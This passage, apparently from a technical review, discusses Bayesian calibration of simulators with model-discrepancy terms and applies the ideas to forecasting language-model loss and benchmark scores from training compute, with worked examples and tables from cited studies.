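O'Hagan's other example involves an object that warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. Its true temperature peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. The simulator has roughly the right shape, a rise followed by an exponential decline. When it is fitted to 91 observations between times 0.2 and 2, just before the peak, the estimated maximum is 14.75 with a standard deviation of 0.38, almost 7 standard deviations too high. Fitting it to observations that run past the peak, to time 4, lowers the estimate to 11.85, but the standard deviation also shrinks to 0.08, so the estimate is still 4 standard deviations too low.

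### Adding the Gaussian process

With a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ, the posterior for the slope becomes much wider and no longer converges on the wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true slope of 0.65. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, repeated the example with 60 observations and got a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.57 without the discrepancy term and 0.48 to 0.58 with it. The midpoint of the wider interval, 0.53, is further from the true slope than the plain regression estimate. This is probably because strongly correlated errors give more weight to differences between distant points, and the machine's output rises by only 0.54 per unit of effort between x = 0.1 and x = 4.

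Inside the range, however, a wrong slope does not harm predictions, because the discrepancy corrects for it. At x = 1.5, the fitted line gives 0.85, whereas the machine produces 0.91. The inferred discrepancy makes up the missing 0.06, more exactly as observations are added. Tuo and Wu prove, for a common family of correlation functions, that the prediction converges to the truth at every point inside the range as the observed points fill it. Their error bound holds for all parameter values that the prior allows.

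The correction c*ᵀC⁻¹δ fades to zero away from the data because every correlation in c* does. Suppose there is a single noiseless observation at x = 4, the slope is 0.565, and the correlation between points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). The discrepancy at x = 4 is −0.093. At x = 6 the correlation is 0.135, so the correction is only −0.013, but the correction needed there is −0.39. With many observations the weights are more complicated, but the correction still fades to zero far enough from the data, leaving only the calibrated line as the prediction.

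The interval widens outside the data, by up to τ and by the uncertainty in the slope. O'Hagan found the prediction at x = 6 acceptable because of this widening, but says that predictions get worse as x increases and that extra observations between 0 and 4 do not help. At x = 20 the machine produces 6.5, while slopes of 0.48 to 0.58 predict 9.6 to 11.6. A τ learned from errors of about 0.1 is too small to cover the difference.

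### Why more data do not settle the slope

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The slope is not. For any value of b, define

δ_b(x) = ζ(x) − bx

Then bx + δ_b(x) equals ζ(x), so every slope b, paired with its own discrepancy, gives the observations the same distribution. With b = 0.65 the discrepancy is −0.0325x²/(1 + 0.05x), which reaches −0.43 at x = 4. With b = 0.4 it is positive and reaches 0.57 at the same point. Only the priors on b and δ can therefore distinguish between the pairs. A zero-mean process prior on δ gives more probability to small discrepancies, which shifts the slope estimate away from 0.65 and towards values where the line alone fits well.

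A solvable case shows why the uncertainty stops shrinking. Suppose there is no measurement noise and δ is a random walk that starts at zero, with independent Gaussian steps whose variance is τ² per unit of x. Between neighbouring points, the output then rises by b times the gap plus one step of δ. The best estimate of b is the total rise divided by the total distance, ζ(4)/4 = 0.54, and its standard deviation is τ/√4 = τ/2. Neither depends on the number of points between 0 and 4.

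Extrapolation has a separate identifiability problem, which also occurs with loss formulas. Changing δ only outside the range from 0 to 4 leaves the fit unchanged but can move the forecast at x = 6 to any value, even if the slope is known.

### Prior knowledge of the discrepancy

The repair that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan propose is to build in what an engineer would know about friction. It vanishes at zero effort and grows as effort increases. They therefore conditioned the Gaussian process on four facts:

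δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

Differentiating ζ(x) = bx + δ(x) at the origin gives ζ′(0) = b + δ′(0), so if δ′(0) = 0, the slope b must equal the real curve's gradient at zero, 0.65, which can be estimated from data near zero. The inequalities help when such data are few. The real gradient at x = 0.5 is 0.619, and since δ′(0.5) is negative, b must be larger than 0.619, which is enough to exclude 0.565. With these constraints, the posterior for the slope recovers the true value.

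At x = 1.5 the constraints matter little, because the data already determine the sum of the line and the discrepancy. At x = 6 they have two opposing effects. The correct slope alone predicts 3.9, a far worse forecast than the wrong slope's 3.39, because the wrong slope had absorbed part of the friction. The forecast is good only if the discrepancy keeps falling to −0.9. At x = 4 the discrepancy is −0.43 and falling by 0.20 per unit. If it continued at that rate, the forecast at x = 6 would be 3.07. If it faded back to zero, the forecast would be 3.9. None of the four constraints determines which happens, so the forecast depends on the correlation length. O'Hagan likewise concludes that learning a physical parameter requires knowledge of δ within the data, and that extrapolation also requires knowledge of δ outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

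Another way to supply such knowledge is through the covariance. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, teaching material from a training programme in nuclear theory, uses

K(x, x′) = c²(xx′)^r · exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

The prior standard deviation of δ at x is then c·x^r, which is zero at the origin and grows with x. With r above 1, the discrepancy also has zero gradient at the origin, as the simple machine requires. Far from the data, the mean prediction still returns to the simulator, but the interval keeps widening instead of levelling off at τ, which better reflects what is known there. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model* applies the idea to a ball falling through air from a 60-metre tower. A standard process predicts well at times with measurements, but a robust estimate of gravitational acceleration requires the more informed process.

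### Making the best fit the definition

Tuo and Wu took another way out in 2015 with a method called L2 calibration. They define the target as the parameter value that minimises the squared distance between simulator and reality over the chosen region:

θ* = argmin ∫ [ζ(x) − f(x, θ)]² dx

This value is identifiable under mild conditions, since unlimited data would reveal ζ throughout the region. For the simple machine it is the least-squares limit, 0.565. The method therefore treats as correct the value that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan treated as biased. In addition to the data, it relies on a choice to seek the closest average fit over this region, with every x weighted equally. That choice is sensible for prediction inside the region but has no particular justification for prediction elsewhere, and a different region would give a different value.

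In 2017, Plumlee kept the Gaussian process but restricted it to functions orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, so that changing θ slightly and changing δ can no longer imitate each other. For the line, the gradient with respect to b is x, and the restriction is

∫ xδ(x) dx = 0

Substituting δ(x) = ζ(x) − bx into the orthogonality condition gives b = ∫xζ dx/∫x² dx, which is again 0.565. Compared with L2 calibration, the orthogonal process also yields a posterior for the discrepancy and better predictions within the range. But imposing this condition means assuming that the simulator's error at the target value does not resemble the effect of changing a parameter. Friction in the simple machine violates that assumption, because its effect looks very much like a lower slope.

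### Gibbs posteriors

Woody and colleagues start from the observation that someone who only wants the parameter, for use elsewhere, need not infer the discrepancy at all. They replace the likelihood with a loss function l, such as squared error, and define

p_w(θ | y) ∝ exp(−w·l(y, θ))·π(θ)

This is called a Gibbs posterior. The number w sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If l is the negative log-likelihood, w = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller w gives a wider one.

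They choose w by simulation. They draw a parameter value from the prior, a discrepancy from an assumed distribution, and some noise, and combine them into an artificial dataset. After repeating this many times, they pick the w for which the 95% intervals contain the drawn parameter 95% of the time. Unlike in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the data do not update the prior for the discrepancy, so a wrong assumption about it goes uncorrected.

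For the simple machine, Woody and colleagues assumed no discrepancy over the lowest third of the range and a downward shift over the rest, with all values between 0 and 0.4 equally likely. They compared the result with three other methods, one of which scales down the log-likelihood to account for autocorrelation. The residuals were so strongly correlated that the 60 observations counted as about 1.4 independent ones. The last column of the table gives each interval multiplied by 6, which is what the line alone would predict at x = 6. The true slope is 0.65, and the true output at x = 6 is 3.0.

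| Method | 95% interval for the slope | Line at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 0.56 to 0.57 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| Zero-mean Gaussian process | 0.48 to 0.58 | 2.88 to 3.48 |
| Likelihood scaled for autocorrelation | 0.43 to 0.70 | 2.58 to 4.20 |
| Gibbs posterior, assumed shift | 0.58 to 0.70 | 3.48 to 4.20 |

The Gibbs interval contains the true slope, but its line misses the true output even with the largest assumed shift subtracted. The Gaussian process misses the slope but covers the output. Only the scaled likelihood covers both, and its interval at x = 6 is too wide to be of much use. A method can therefore recover a parameter well and extrapolate badly, or the reverse.

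Most of the correction to the slope comes from the assumed shift. Its average, 0.2 over the upper two thirds of the range, raises the least-squares slope from 0.565 to about 0.63. Woody and colleagues call the example contrived and say that without such information the method would produce poor inferences.

### Constraints on the average error

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) supplies a weaker kind of knowledge, on the grounds that conditions on the derivatives of a discrepancy are hard to come by. It splits the discrepancy at any trial value θ into two parts:

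δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)·(θ − θ_p)

Here θ_p is the true physical value, α is the error that remains even at that value, and β describes the error from using another one. The split is identifiable once the analyst fixes the integral of α over some region. For the simple machine, setting the integral from 0.2 to 4 to −c gives

b = (4.58 + c)/7.98

The slope estimate depends directly on what the analyst knows about the average error, c. Setting c = 0 gives a slope of 0.574, barely better than L2 calibration. Recovering the true slope requires c = 0.60, the total friction over the range. Requiring the error to average zero only between 0.2 and 1, where friction is slight, gives 0.63.

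Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extend this to simulators that respond non-linearly to their parameters. They add a residual term, (θ − θ_p)²·ω(x, θ), with a Gaussian process for ω, and require the residual to average zero over the same regions. A model with several parameters needs one region for each. The proof of identifiability starts with two values, θ₁ and θ₂, that both describe the same discrepancy. Setting θ = θ₁ in both descriptions and integrating over the region cancels the two α terms, which have the same integral, and removes the residual, which integrates to zero. This leaves (θ₁ − θ₂)·∫β₂(x)dx = 0, where β₂ belongs to the second description, so the two values must be equal unless that integral is zero.

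On simulated problems, their method was far more accurate than the methods it was compared with. In one of them, the true function is 2.5x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1. The table gives mean squared errors in the parameter, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Method | 11 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 2,431 | 2,881 |
| L2 calibration | 6,239 | 6,412 |
| Decomposition without residual term | 38 | 7.7 |
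| Li and Xiong | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The estimates in the last row are too accurate to come from the physical observations. The noise in those observations has a standard deviation of 0.1, so with 11 of them even an analyst who knew the discrepancy exactly could not get an unbiased estimate with a mean squared error below 26 × 10⁻⁴. The error also doesn't fall as observations are added. The design of the problem probably explains this. Its simulator contains the term (θ − 2.5)², which is centred on the true value, and the residual term has the same form. The simulator runs, which are almost free of noise, can then identify 2.5 without any physical data. Four of the five simulated problems have this feature, which a real simulator would have no reason to share, and all five put the true value at the midpoint of the prior range.

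The application to mirrors is better evidence because it uses real measurements rather than a constructed example. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, used to make advanced chips, relies on mirrors built from many thin layers. Heating makes these layers diffuse into each other, so the mirrors reflect less. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements of reflectance after annealing at 250 to 500 degrees for various times. Their simulator has two unknown parameters, the strength of the barrier between layers and how sensitive diffusion is to heat. They fitted five methods to the measurements at up to 400 degrees and used them to predict the measurements at higher temperatures.

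| Method | RMSE above 400 degrees | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian version of L2 calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Decomposition without residual term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal process and the L2 method both gave narrow, well-behaved posteriors for the two parameters, but their intervals missed the true values too often. A concentrated posterior therefore did not indicate a trustworthy forecast. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the parameters almost undetermined, yet its intervals were reliable.

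Li and Xiong attribute their lower error to recovering the physical parameters, but the true values are unknown, so the forecast supports this only indirectly. They had no prior information about the average error, so they set it to zero in two temperature bands, 250 to 375 and 375 to 400. The constraint in the upper band forces the calibrated simulator to match the average reflectance right next to the region it has to predict. This must help, but the version without the residual term had the same constraint and its error was two and a half times as large. Their forecast also relies on the remaining discrepancy α fading towards zero beyond the data, an assumption that would fail for the simple machine.

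The mirror result comes from a single split of one dataset, whose raw values Li and Xiong modified for confidentiality. The nominal 90% intervals had 100% coverage, which also suggests that they were somewhat too wide. The test region extends 100 degrees beyond a fitted range of 150 degrees, or two thirds of the range's width, whereas Marin's forecast for Delphi extended beyond its ladder by about 1.2 times the ladder's width on a logarithmic scale of compute.

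## Bayesian fits and a discrepancy term for a compute-loss curve

No published study appears to apply Kennedy and O'Hagan's full method to a curve of loss against training compute, but researchers have tried parts of it. Some put a probability distribution over the constants of a fixed formula, and others let the shape of the curve vary.

### Uncertain constants in a fixed formula

MIST is a family of models trained on text encodings of molecules, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters. To plan its training, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to 138 runs on models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters. Tuning every size separately would have cost at least ten times as much, so many of these runs had poor settings. Wadell and colleagues therefore multiplied the formula by a penalty for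 each hyperparameter:

L(N, D, λ) = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) · ∏ᵢ exp[cᵢ(ln λᵢ − ln λᵢ*)²]

Here λᵢ is the value used for hyperparameter i, λᵢ* is its best value, and cᵢ sets how fast the loss rises as λᵢ moves away from λᵢ*. Sampling all the constants from their posterior distribution took less than one CPU-hour.

The penalties cut the average error from 38.5% to 29.1%. The posterior left E very uncertain but put α/β at 1.75, with a 95% interval of 1.34 to 2.30, so the best amount of data grows faster than the best model size. Forecasts averaged over the posterior reflect this uncertainty in the constants but not the possibility that the formula is wrong, because the model treats every misfit as poor tuning or independent noise. An average error of 29% could easily include a systematic misfit as well.

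Wadell and colleagues also compared variants of the law by WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC. WAIC scores each run by its probability averaged over the posterior, with a penalty for how much that probability varies between posterior draws. In the original law, the best learning rate depends on the number of parameters. After choosing the settings for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, they tried a variant in which the best learning rate depends on layer width instead. The average error fell to 20%, and WAIC improved.

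The two versions predict very different learning rates for large models. From the 28-million-parameter MIST model to the largest one at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate rises by about 18% under the original law and falls by two thirds under the revised law. Comparing them by WAIC was therefore useful, although WAIC, like AIC, estimates accuracy only on new runs of the sizes already trained.

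A posterior over the constants can also help researchers decide which runs to pay for. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, approximate the posterior by several Gaussian distributions, one around each local optimum of the fit. The variance of the forecast for the large runs then has two parts:

V = Σ wₖVₖ + Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)²

where wₖ is the weight of optimum k, fₖ is its forecast, Vₖ is the variance of the forecast around it, and f̄ is the weighted average forecast. Their method, SL², repeatedly picks the run with the largest expected reduction in V relative to a power of its cost, then refits the law.

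They tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight groups, withholding the most expensive runs. The budget was 10% of the total training cost in six groups and 50% in the other two. The average R² on the withheld runs was 0.79, compared with about 0.71 for fits to all the available runs. Removing the first term of V from the selection rule usually did more harm than removing the second, so uncertainty around each optimum generally mattered more than disagreement between optima.

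Li and colleagues attribute the poorer forecasts from fitting all the runs to misspecification, which may also be why Skaling's full fit did worse than its sparse one. SL² still assumes that its formula is right, so V includes only uncertainty about the constants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SL² may be unreliable when there is an abrupt change that the small runs don't show and the formula doesn't allow.

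### Letting the shape of the curve vary

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) treated the formula itself as uncertain. They wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves and trained a transformer on 1.6 million of them to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. The transformer outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of loss. This kind of training approximates Bayesian prediction, with the curve generator as the prior.

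The generator joins up to four segments from two families of falling curves. Some of the resulting artificial curves fall throughout, while others fall, rise and fall again, imitating double descent, in which test error temporarily rises as models or datasets grow.

Lee and colleagues compared the network with single fitted curves and with fixed formulas whose constants they sampled from a posterior. Errors in the table are root-mean-square in the logarithm of the outcome. Log-likelihoods are averaged over held-out points, and higher is better.

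| Curves | Error, best single fit | Error, network | Log-likelihood, best sampled formula | Log-likelihood, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 0.041 | 0.028 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Language tasks (44) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 2.53 | 2.77 |
| Language-model training (192) | 0.041 | 0.027 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.047 | 0.034 | 1.25 | 2.57 |

Sampling only the constants ignores the possibility that the functional form is wrong, and the problem is clearest on the double-descent curves. A plain power law had an average log-likelihood of −10.6 there because no choice of constants lets the curve rise. Widening the prior by adding rising segments to the generator reduced the network's error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033 but raised it on the language tasks from 0.015 to 0.019.

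The network's intervals are less impressive than its forecasts. Lee and colleagues measured calibration by the mean squared gap between stated and observed frequencies. The network was the best calibrated method on three of the four datasets, but its scores of 0.05 to 0.11 correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. These scores may be inflated because errors along one curve tend to go in the same direction, but they are still a reason not to trust the intervals as stated.

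The prior also leaves out curves that are falling at the last observation and break afterwards, which is the case that matters most for forecasting a much larger run. Lee and colleagues excluded these training examples because they considered such breaks too hard to predict and thought including them would produce excessive uncertainty. The network therefore accounts for many ways a formula could be wrong within the data, but it extends a curve that is falling at the end of the data as if the trend will continue unchanged. The artificial curves also span only a 100-fold range of scale, including both data and targets, whereas the extrapolation alone in Marin's forecast for Delphi was 300-fold.

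Gaussian processes can represent unknown shapes too, as Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) showed in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*. They used up to 30 learning curves from small language models of different widths and depths. A Gaussian process that shares information between related models predicted the curves of withheld models. They then fitted a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the lowest losses at each level of compute, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

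The slope was −0.056 using all the curves. The slope predicted using 34% of the compute was −0.052, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between repeats. Using 21%, it was −0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.002, more than six standard deviations from the full-data slope. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the lines with slopes −0.043 and −0.056 differ by roughly 15% in loss. The Gaussian process allows flexible learning curves, but the scaling law drawn through them has no discrepancy term, and the spread between repeats does not measure the scaling law's error.

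Schram and colleagues also tested ways to choose which model to train next. Picking the one with the most uncertain predicted curve gave more consistent scaling laws than picking at random. Training the largest models first gave similar average accuracy but used more compute.

### The nearest approach to Kennedy and O'Hagan

Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, came closest to a scaling law with a discrepancy. They predicted how much a medical image classifier would improve with more labelled images. Their Gaussian process has a power law as its mean and a stationary covariance in the logarithm of dataset size. This is equivalent to adding a discrepancy to the power law whose typical size is the same at every scale. Priors limit the highest attainable score, the size of the discrepancy and the distance over which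 it stays correlated.

Harvey and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets of 60 to 360 images and forecast ROC AUC at up to 20,000 images, about 56 times the largest size used for fitting. They compared the power law with an arctangent curve as the model's mean. For each task, they repeated the measurement 100 times at 20,000 images and counted how often the 95% interval contained the result. The first three tasks identify findings on chest X-rays, and the others identify views of the heart in ultrasound images.

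| Task | Power law, no priors | Power law, with priors | Arctangent, with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Effusion | 0% | 49% | 40% |
| Infiltration | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| PLAX view | 100% | 100% | 45% |
| PSAX view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A4C view | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| A2C view | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The two right-hand columns use the same kind of discrepancy and the same priors for it, but for infiltration the coverage is 100% with one mean curve and 0% with the other. As with the simple machine, the correction has faded this far from the data. Harvey and colleagues chose a prior with strong correlations only between datasets whose sizes differ by a factor of less than about 1.5, so little of the correction remains at a factor of 56.

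For effusion, coverage with the power law and priors fell from 100% at 5,000 images to 94% at 10,000 and 49% at 20,000, because the error kept growing while the interval was no longer widening much. However, each task provides only one curve, so 100 repeated measurements of the same point are not independent tests of the method.

Their intervals also omit part of the uncertainty. Harvey and colleagues included a discrepancy term but fixed the power law's constants at their best-fitting values, which leaves out parameter uncertainty. The MIST law accounts for that uncertainty but has no discrepancy term. A full treatment needs both, as well as a reason to believe that the discrepancy behaves as assumed at the scale of the large run.

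### A worked example with five runs

An example with made-up numbers shows how much that last assumption matters. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose that ln L falls linearly with u. A developer has runs at u = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The noise in ln L has a standard deviation of 0.002, or about 0.2% of the loss. The target is at u = 4.5, which is 2.5 decades beyond the largest run, or 316 times its compute.

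If the straight line is right, the variance of its forecast is

σ²·[1/n + (u − ū)²/Σ(uᵢ − ū)²] = 0.002² · (1/5 + 3.5²/2.5)

where ū is the average position of the runs. The standard error is 0.0045.

If the discrepancy is zero within the ladder and stationary beyond it, with a standard deviation of 0.003, the forecast error becomes √(0.0045² + 0.003²) = 0.0054, so the forecast looks almost as precise as before.

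Suppose instead that the slope drifts as a random walk beyond the ladder, with a variance of q² per decade. A change in slope at distance s beyond the largest run acts over the remaining h − s decades, so at distance h the discrepancy has variance

q²∫₀ʰ (h − s)² ds = q²h³/3

With q = 0.01 (in units of log loss per decade^1.5), the discrepancy at the target has a standard deviation of 0.0228, and the total error is 0.023, five times the line's standard error. This much drift in the slope is not excessive. If the loss falls as C^(−0.05), the slope is −0.115 per decade and typically changes by about 9% over one decade.

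With that slope, the 95% interval from the line alone corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute either way, and including drift widens it to a factor of 2.5.

If the discrepancy is zero within the ladder, the five runs provide no evidence about it. A fairer test lets the slope drift from the first run. Fitting a line to five runs leaves three independent combinations of residuals, and in the table each is set to the size that noise alone would typically produce. The last column gives the likelihood with no drift divided by the likelihood with the stated drift.

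| Drift q | Error if drift starts after the ladder | Error if drift starts at the first run | Likelihood ratio favouring no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 5.6 |

The usual 5% cut-off corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6.8, so the five runs do not rule out even q = 0.03, which would make the forecast error over 20 times the line's standard error. If the slope really drifted with q = 0.01, the runs would also give only weak evidence of it, typically favouring drift by a factor of about 2.7. These figures assume that the developer knows the noise exactly, and estimating it from the same residuals would weaken the evidence further.

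The assumption about drift also changes which runs are worth doing. One run at u = 3.5, a tenth of the target's compute, uses as much compute as nearly 22 more copies of the whole ladder. If the line is right, the copies reduce the forecast error to 0.0009, compared with 0.0024 for the large run. With a drift of 0.01 beyond the ladder, the copies leave the error at 0.023, while the large run reduces it to 0.0095. A selection rule that assumes the formula is right can therefore lead to the wrong experiment.

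### Which prior constraints are defensible

Requiring loss to fall as compute grows does almost nothing to limit the drift in the worked example. With a slope of −0.115, the line falls by 0.29 between the largest run and the target, so a forecast would have to be more than 12 standard errors (of 0.023 each) above the line before the constraint excluded it. The constraint is easy to defend for the best attainable loss, since a developer with a larger budget can always leave part of it unused, but a particular large run can still do worse, for example because training becomes unstable.

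A positive floor is equally defensible. Real text is not perfectly predictable, so no model can reach a cross-entropy of zero. But merely requiring E to be positive has no effect at any particular scale, because E could be tiny. The value of E matters a great deal, as two curves in the blog post *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* illustrate. One follows the 2020 scaling law, which has no floor:

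L = 26.387/10^(0.05c)

The other has the original Chinchilla floor:

L = 1.69 + 514.5/10^(0.156c) + 560.2/10^(0.1512c)

where c is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP. At 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, the two curves differ by at most 1.3%. At 10^23.5 FLOP, the same 2.5 decades beyond the data as in the worked example, they give losses of 1.76 and 1.96, a gap of 11%.

Because of the floor, a symmetric random walk also describes the drift poorly. On the second curve, the slope of log loss flattens from about −0.125 per decade around 10^20 FLOP to −0.048 between 10^23 and 10^24. A random walk with q = 0.01 would typically change the slope by only 0.019 over that range, and would be as likely to steepen it as to flatten it. It is better to model the expected flattening with E and use δ for departures from that curve.

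A broad prior for E, from zero to somewhat below the lowest observed loss, is reasonable. A narrow prior around the Chinchilla value would be hard to justify for other data, since this loss floor depends on the text and the tokenizer.

The uninformed baseline, L₀ in Bryant and Liu's formula, caps the predicted loss at about 10. This keeps the formula sensible for very small runs, where a pure power law can predict an absurdly high loss, but it rules out almost nothing at a target loss near 2. All three constraints can improve the formula, but none gives a useful value for q.

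### Learning the drift from past large runs

Forecasts of earlier large runs could supply that value. Each one gives an error at a known distance h, and if the drift model is right, the error's variance is the line's own variance plus q²h³/3. Marin's forecast for Delphi, for example, missed by 0.2% at 2.5 decades. If we ignore the line's own error, that miss gives an estimate of q = 0.0009, with a 95% interval from 0.0004 to 0.028. A drift of 0.01 would produce a miss this small about 7% of the time, so a single accurate forecast is encouraging but does not rule out a drift large enough to spoil the next one.

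With ten independent forecasts at the same distance, the 95% interval for the typical error would narrow to between 0.70 and 1.75 times the observed value. The forecasts would have to be preregistered and come from comparable recipes, with failures reported too.

Tests at shorter distances need less compute but are less useful. With q = 0.01, the drift adds an error of only 0.002 at half a decade beyond the ladder, the same as the noise in one run. At one decade, it adds 0.006. The error at 2.5 decades is almost four times the error at one decade, but that multiplier depends on assuming that the slope follows a random walk.

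*Conformalized Scaling Laws* builds intervals from past errors without modeling the drift. It fits a scaling law to some runs and computes the relative errors on other runs, called the calibration set. For a 90% interval, it takes roughly the 90th percentile of those errors and places a band of that width on either side of each new forecast. The band's width is finite only if there are at least nine calibration runs. In the simulations where ordinary 95% intervals had a joint coverage of 61%, nominal 90% intervals from this method reached 89.7%.

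Like Bryant and Liu's intervals, the conformal band accounts for a wrong formula only to the extent that its effects appear in the recorded errors. The usual proof of coverage assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, so the largest error is equally likely to fall on any of them. A run far beyond the calibration set breaks this assumption if errors grow with scale. In the worked example, calibration errors of about 0.002 would give a 90% band of roughly ±0.003, whereas a drift of 0.01 requires ±0.038. The 89.7% coverage comes from synthetic data, so it does not show how errors grow in real training runs.

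### Averaging over formulas

A forecaster who cannot tell which formula is right can keep several and average their predictions. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecast distribution is

p(y | data) = Σ p(Mₖ | data) · p(y | Mₖ, data)

where p(Mₖ | data) is the posterior probability of formula k, proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The variance of the average forecast has the same two parts as V in SL², with formulas in place of local optima. For the two curves above, equal weights give a forecast of 1.86 at 10^23.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.10 from their disagreement alone. Choosing either curve would hide that uncertainty.

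The weights still depend mostly on how well each formula fits the small runs. A common approximation makes each weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the number of AICc points by which a formula trails the best one. In Everett and Qiu's comparison of five formulas, the one that predicted best at the largest model size trailed by 4.5 points, so it would have received a weight of about 4%. Equal weights would have given it 20%, but a forecaster could not have known from the fitted runs to favour it.

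Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the formulas share. Suppose that each of K formulas has a forecast error with standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. With equal weights, the variance of the average is

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If ρ is 0.8, averaging five formulas reduces the typical error by 8%, and averaging any number reduces it by at most 11%. The formulas would typically disagree by only about 0.45s, so a forecaster who treated that disagreement as the whole uncertainty would understate the error by more than half.

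A high correlation is likely, because the usual formulas are all smooth curves fitted to the same runs, and none of them predicts a bend that begins beyond the largest run. Lee and colleagues' network averages over a huge variety of curves, yet it also predicts no such bend when the data end in a falling segment. Adding more formulas of the same kind does not help, but adding a discrepancy term to the average can, provided its size at the target comes from evidence outside the ladder.

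## Benchmark accuracy as a function of training compute

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but forecasting what the model can do from the same series of smaller models is much harder. The largest model solves 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted a standard curve of accuracy against compute to the Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP, and its forecast for the largest model was 13 percentage points too low. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the extrapolation in compute from 1,000-fold to 10-fold, but the forecast was still 12 points too low.

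### Floors, ceilings and wrong answers

Loss falls smoothly from the smallest run upwards, whereas a score can stay at its floor for most of the ladder. On GSM8K the floor is zero, and the Delphi models stay close to it until about 10^22 FLOP. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, the floor is the 25% that a model would get by guessing. At the other end, no score can exceed 100%, and mislabelled questions can put the real ceiling lower. The usual curve for a score is therefore S-shaped:

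S(C) = c + (u − c)/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log C)))

Here c is the floor, u is the ceiling, b sets the steepness and a sets the position. Runs on the flat lower part of the curve give almost no information about b, and runs below the midpoint give little about u.

Van Adrichem and colleagues extracted more information from the small models by making the benchmark easier. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or mixed its next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it. They fitted one S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of log compute and help, then set the help to zero to forecast the original score. When fitted to the Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the curve predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. Across Delphi and several families of released models, the median error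 fell from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons exclude families in which every model already scores above zero, where help adds less. The method also assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, which held better for some families than for others.

Multiple-choice scores have a further problem, because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of a score in five model families. It starts with the probability the model gives the right answer among all possible continuations. The next step rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one. The model's choice is the option with the highest probability, and it scores 1 if right and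 0 otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one across the answer options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring by accuracy reduced it further. Accuracy also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question, it answers correctly when the three wrong options share the rest equally, but wrongly when one of them gets all of it. Averaging over many questions does not remove this problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options matter only when one of them competes with the right answer, and so need not cancel out. Forecasting accuracy from probabilities would require forecasting the probability of each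 wrong option too, and the total on the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

### A likelihood for scores

A score is a count of correct answers divided by the number of questions, which suggests a different noise model from the Gaussian one with equal variances. If a model answers m questions, each with probability p of success, the number correct, k, has a binomial distribution with log-likelihood

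ln ℓ = k ln p + (m − k) ln(1 − p) + constant

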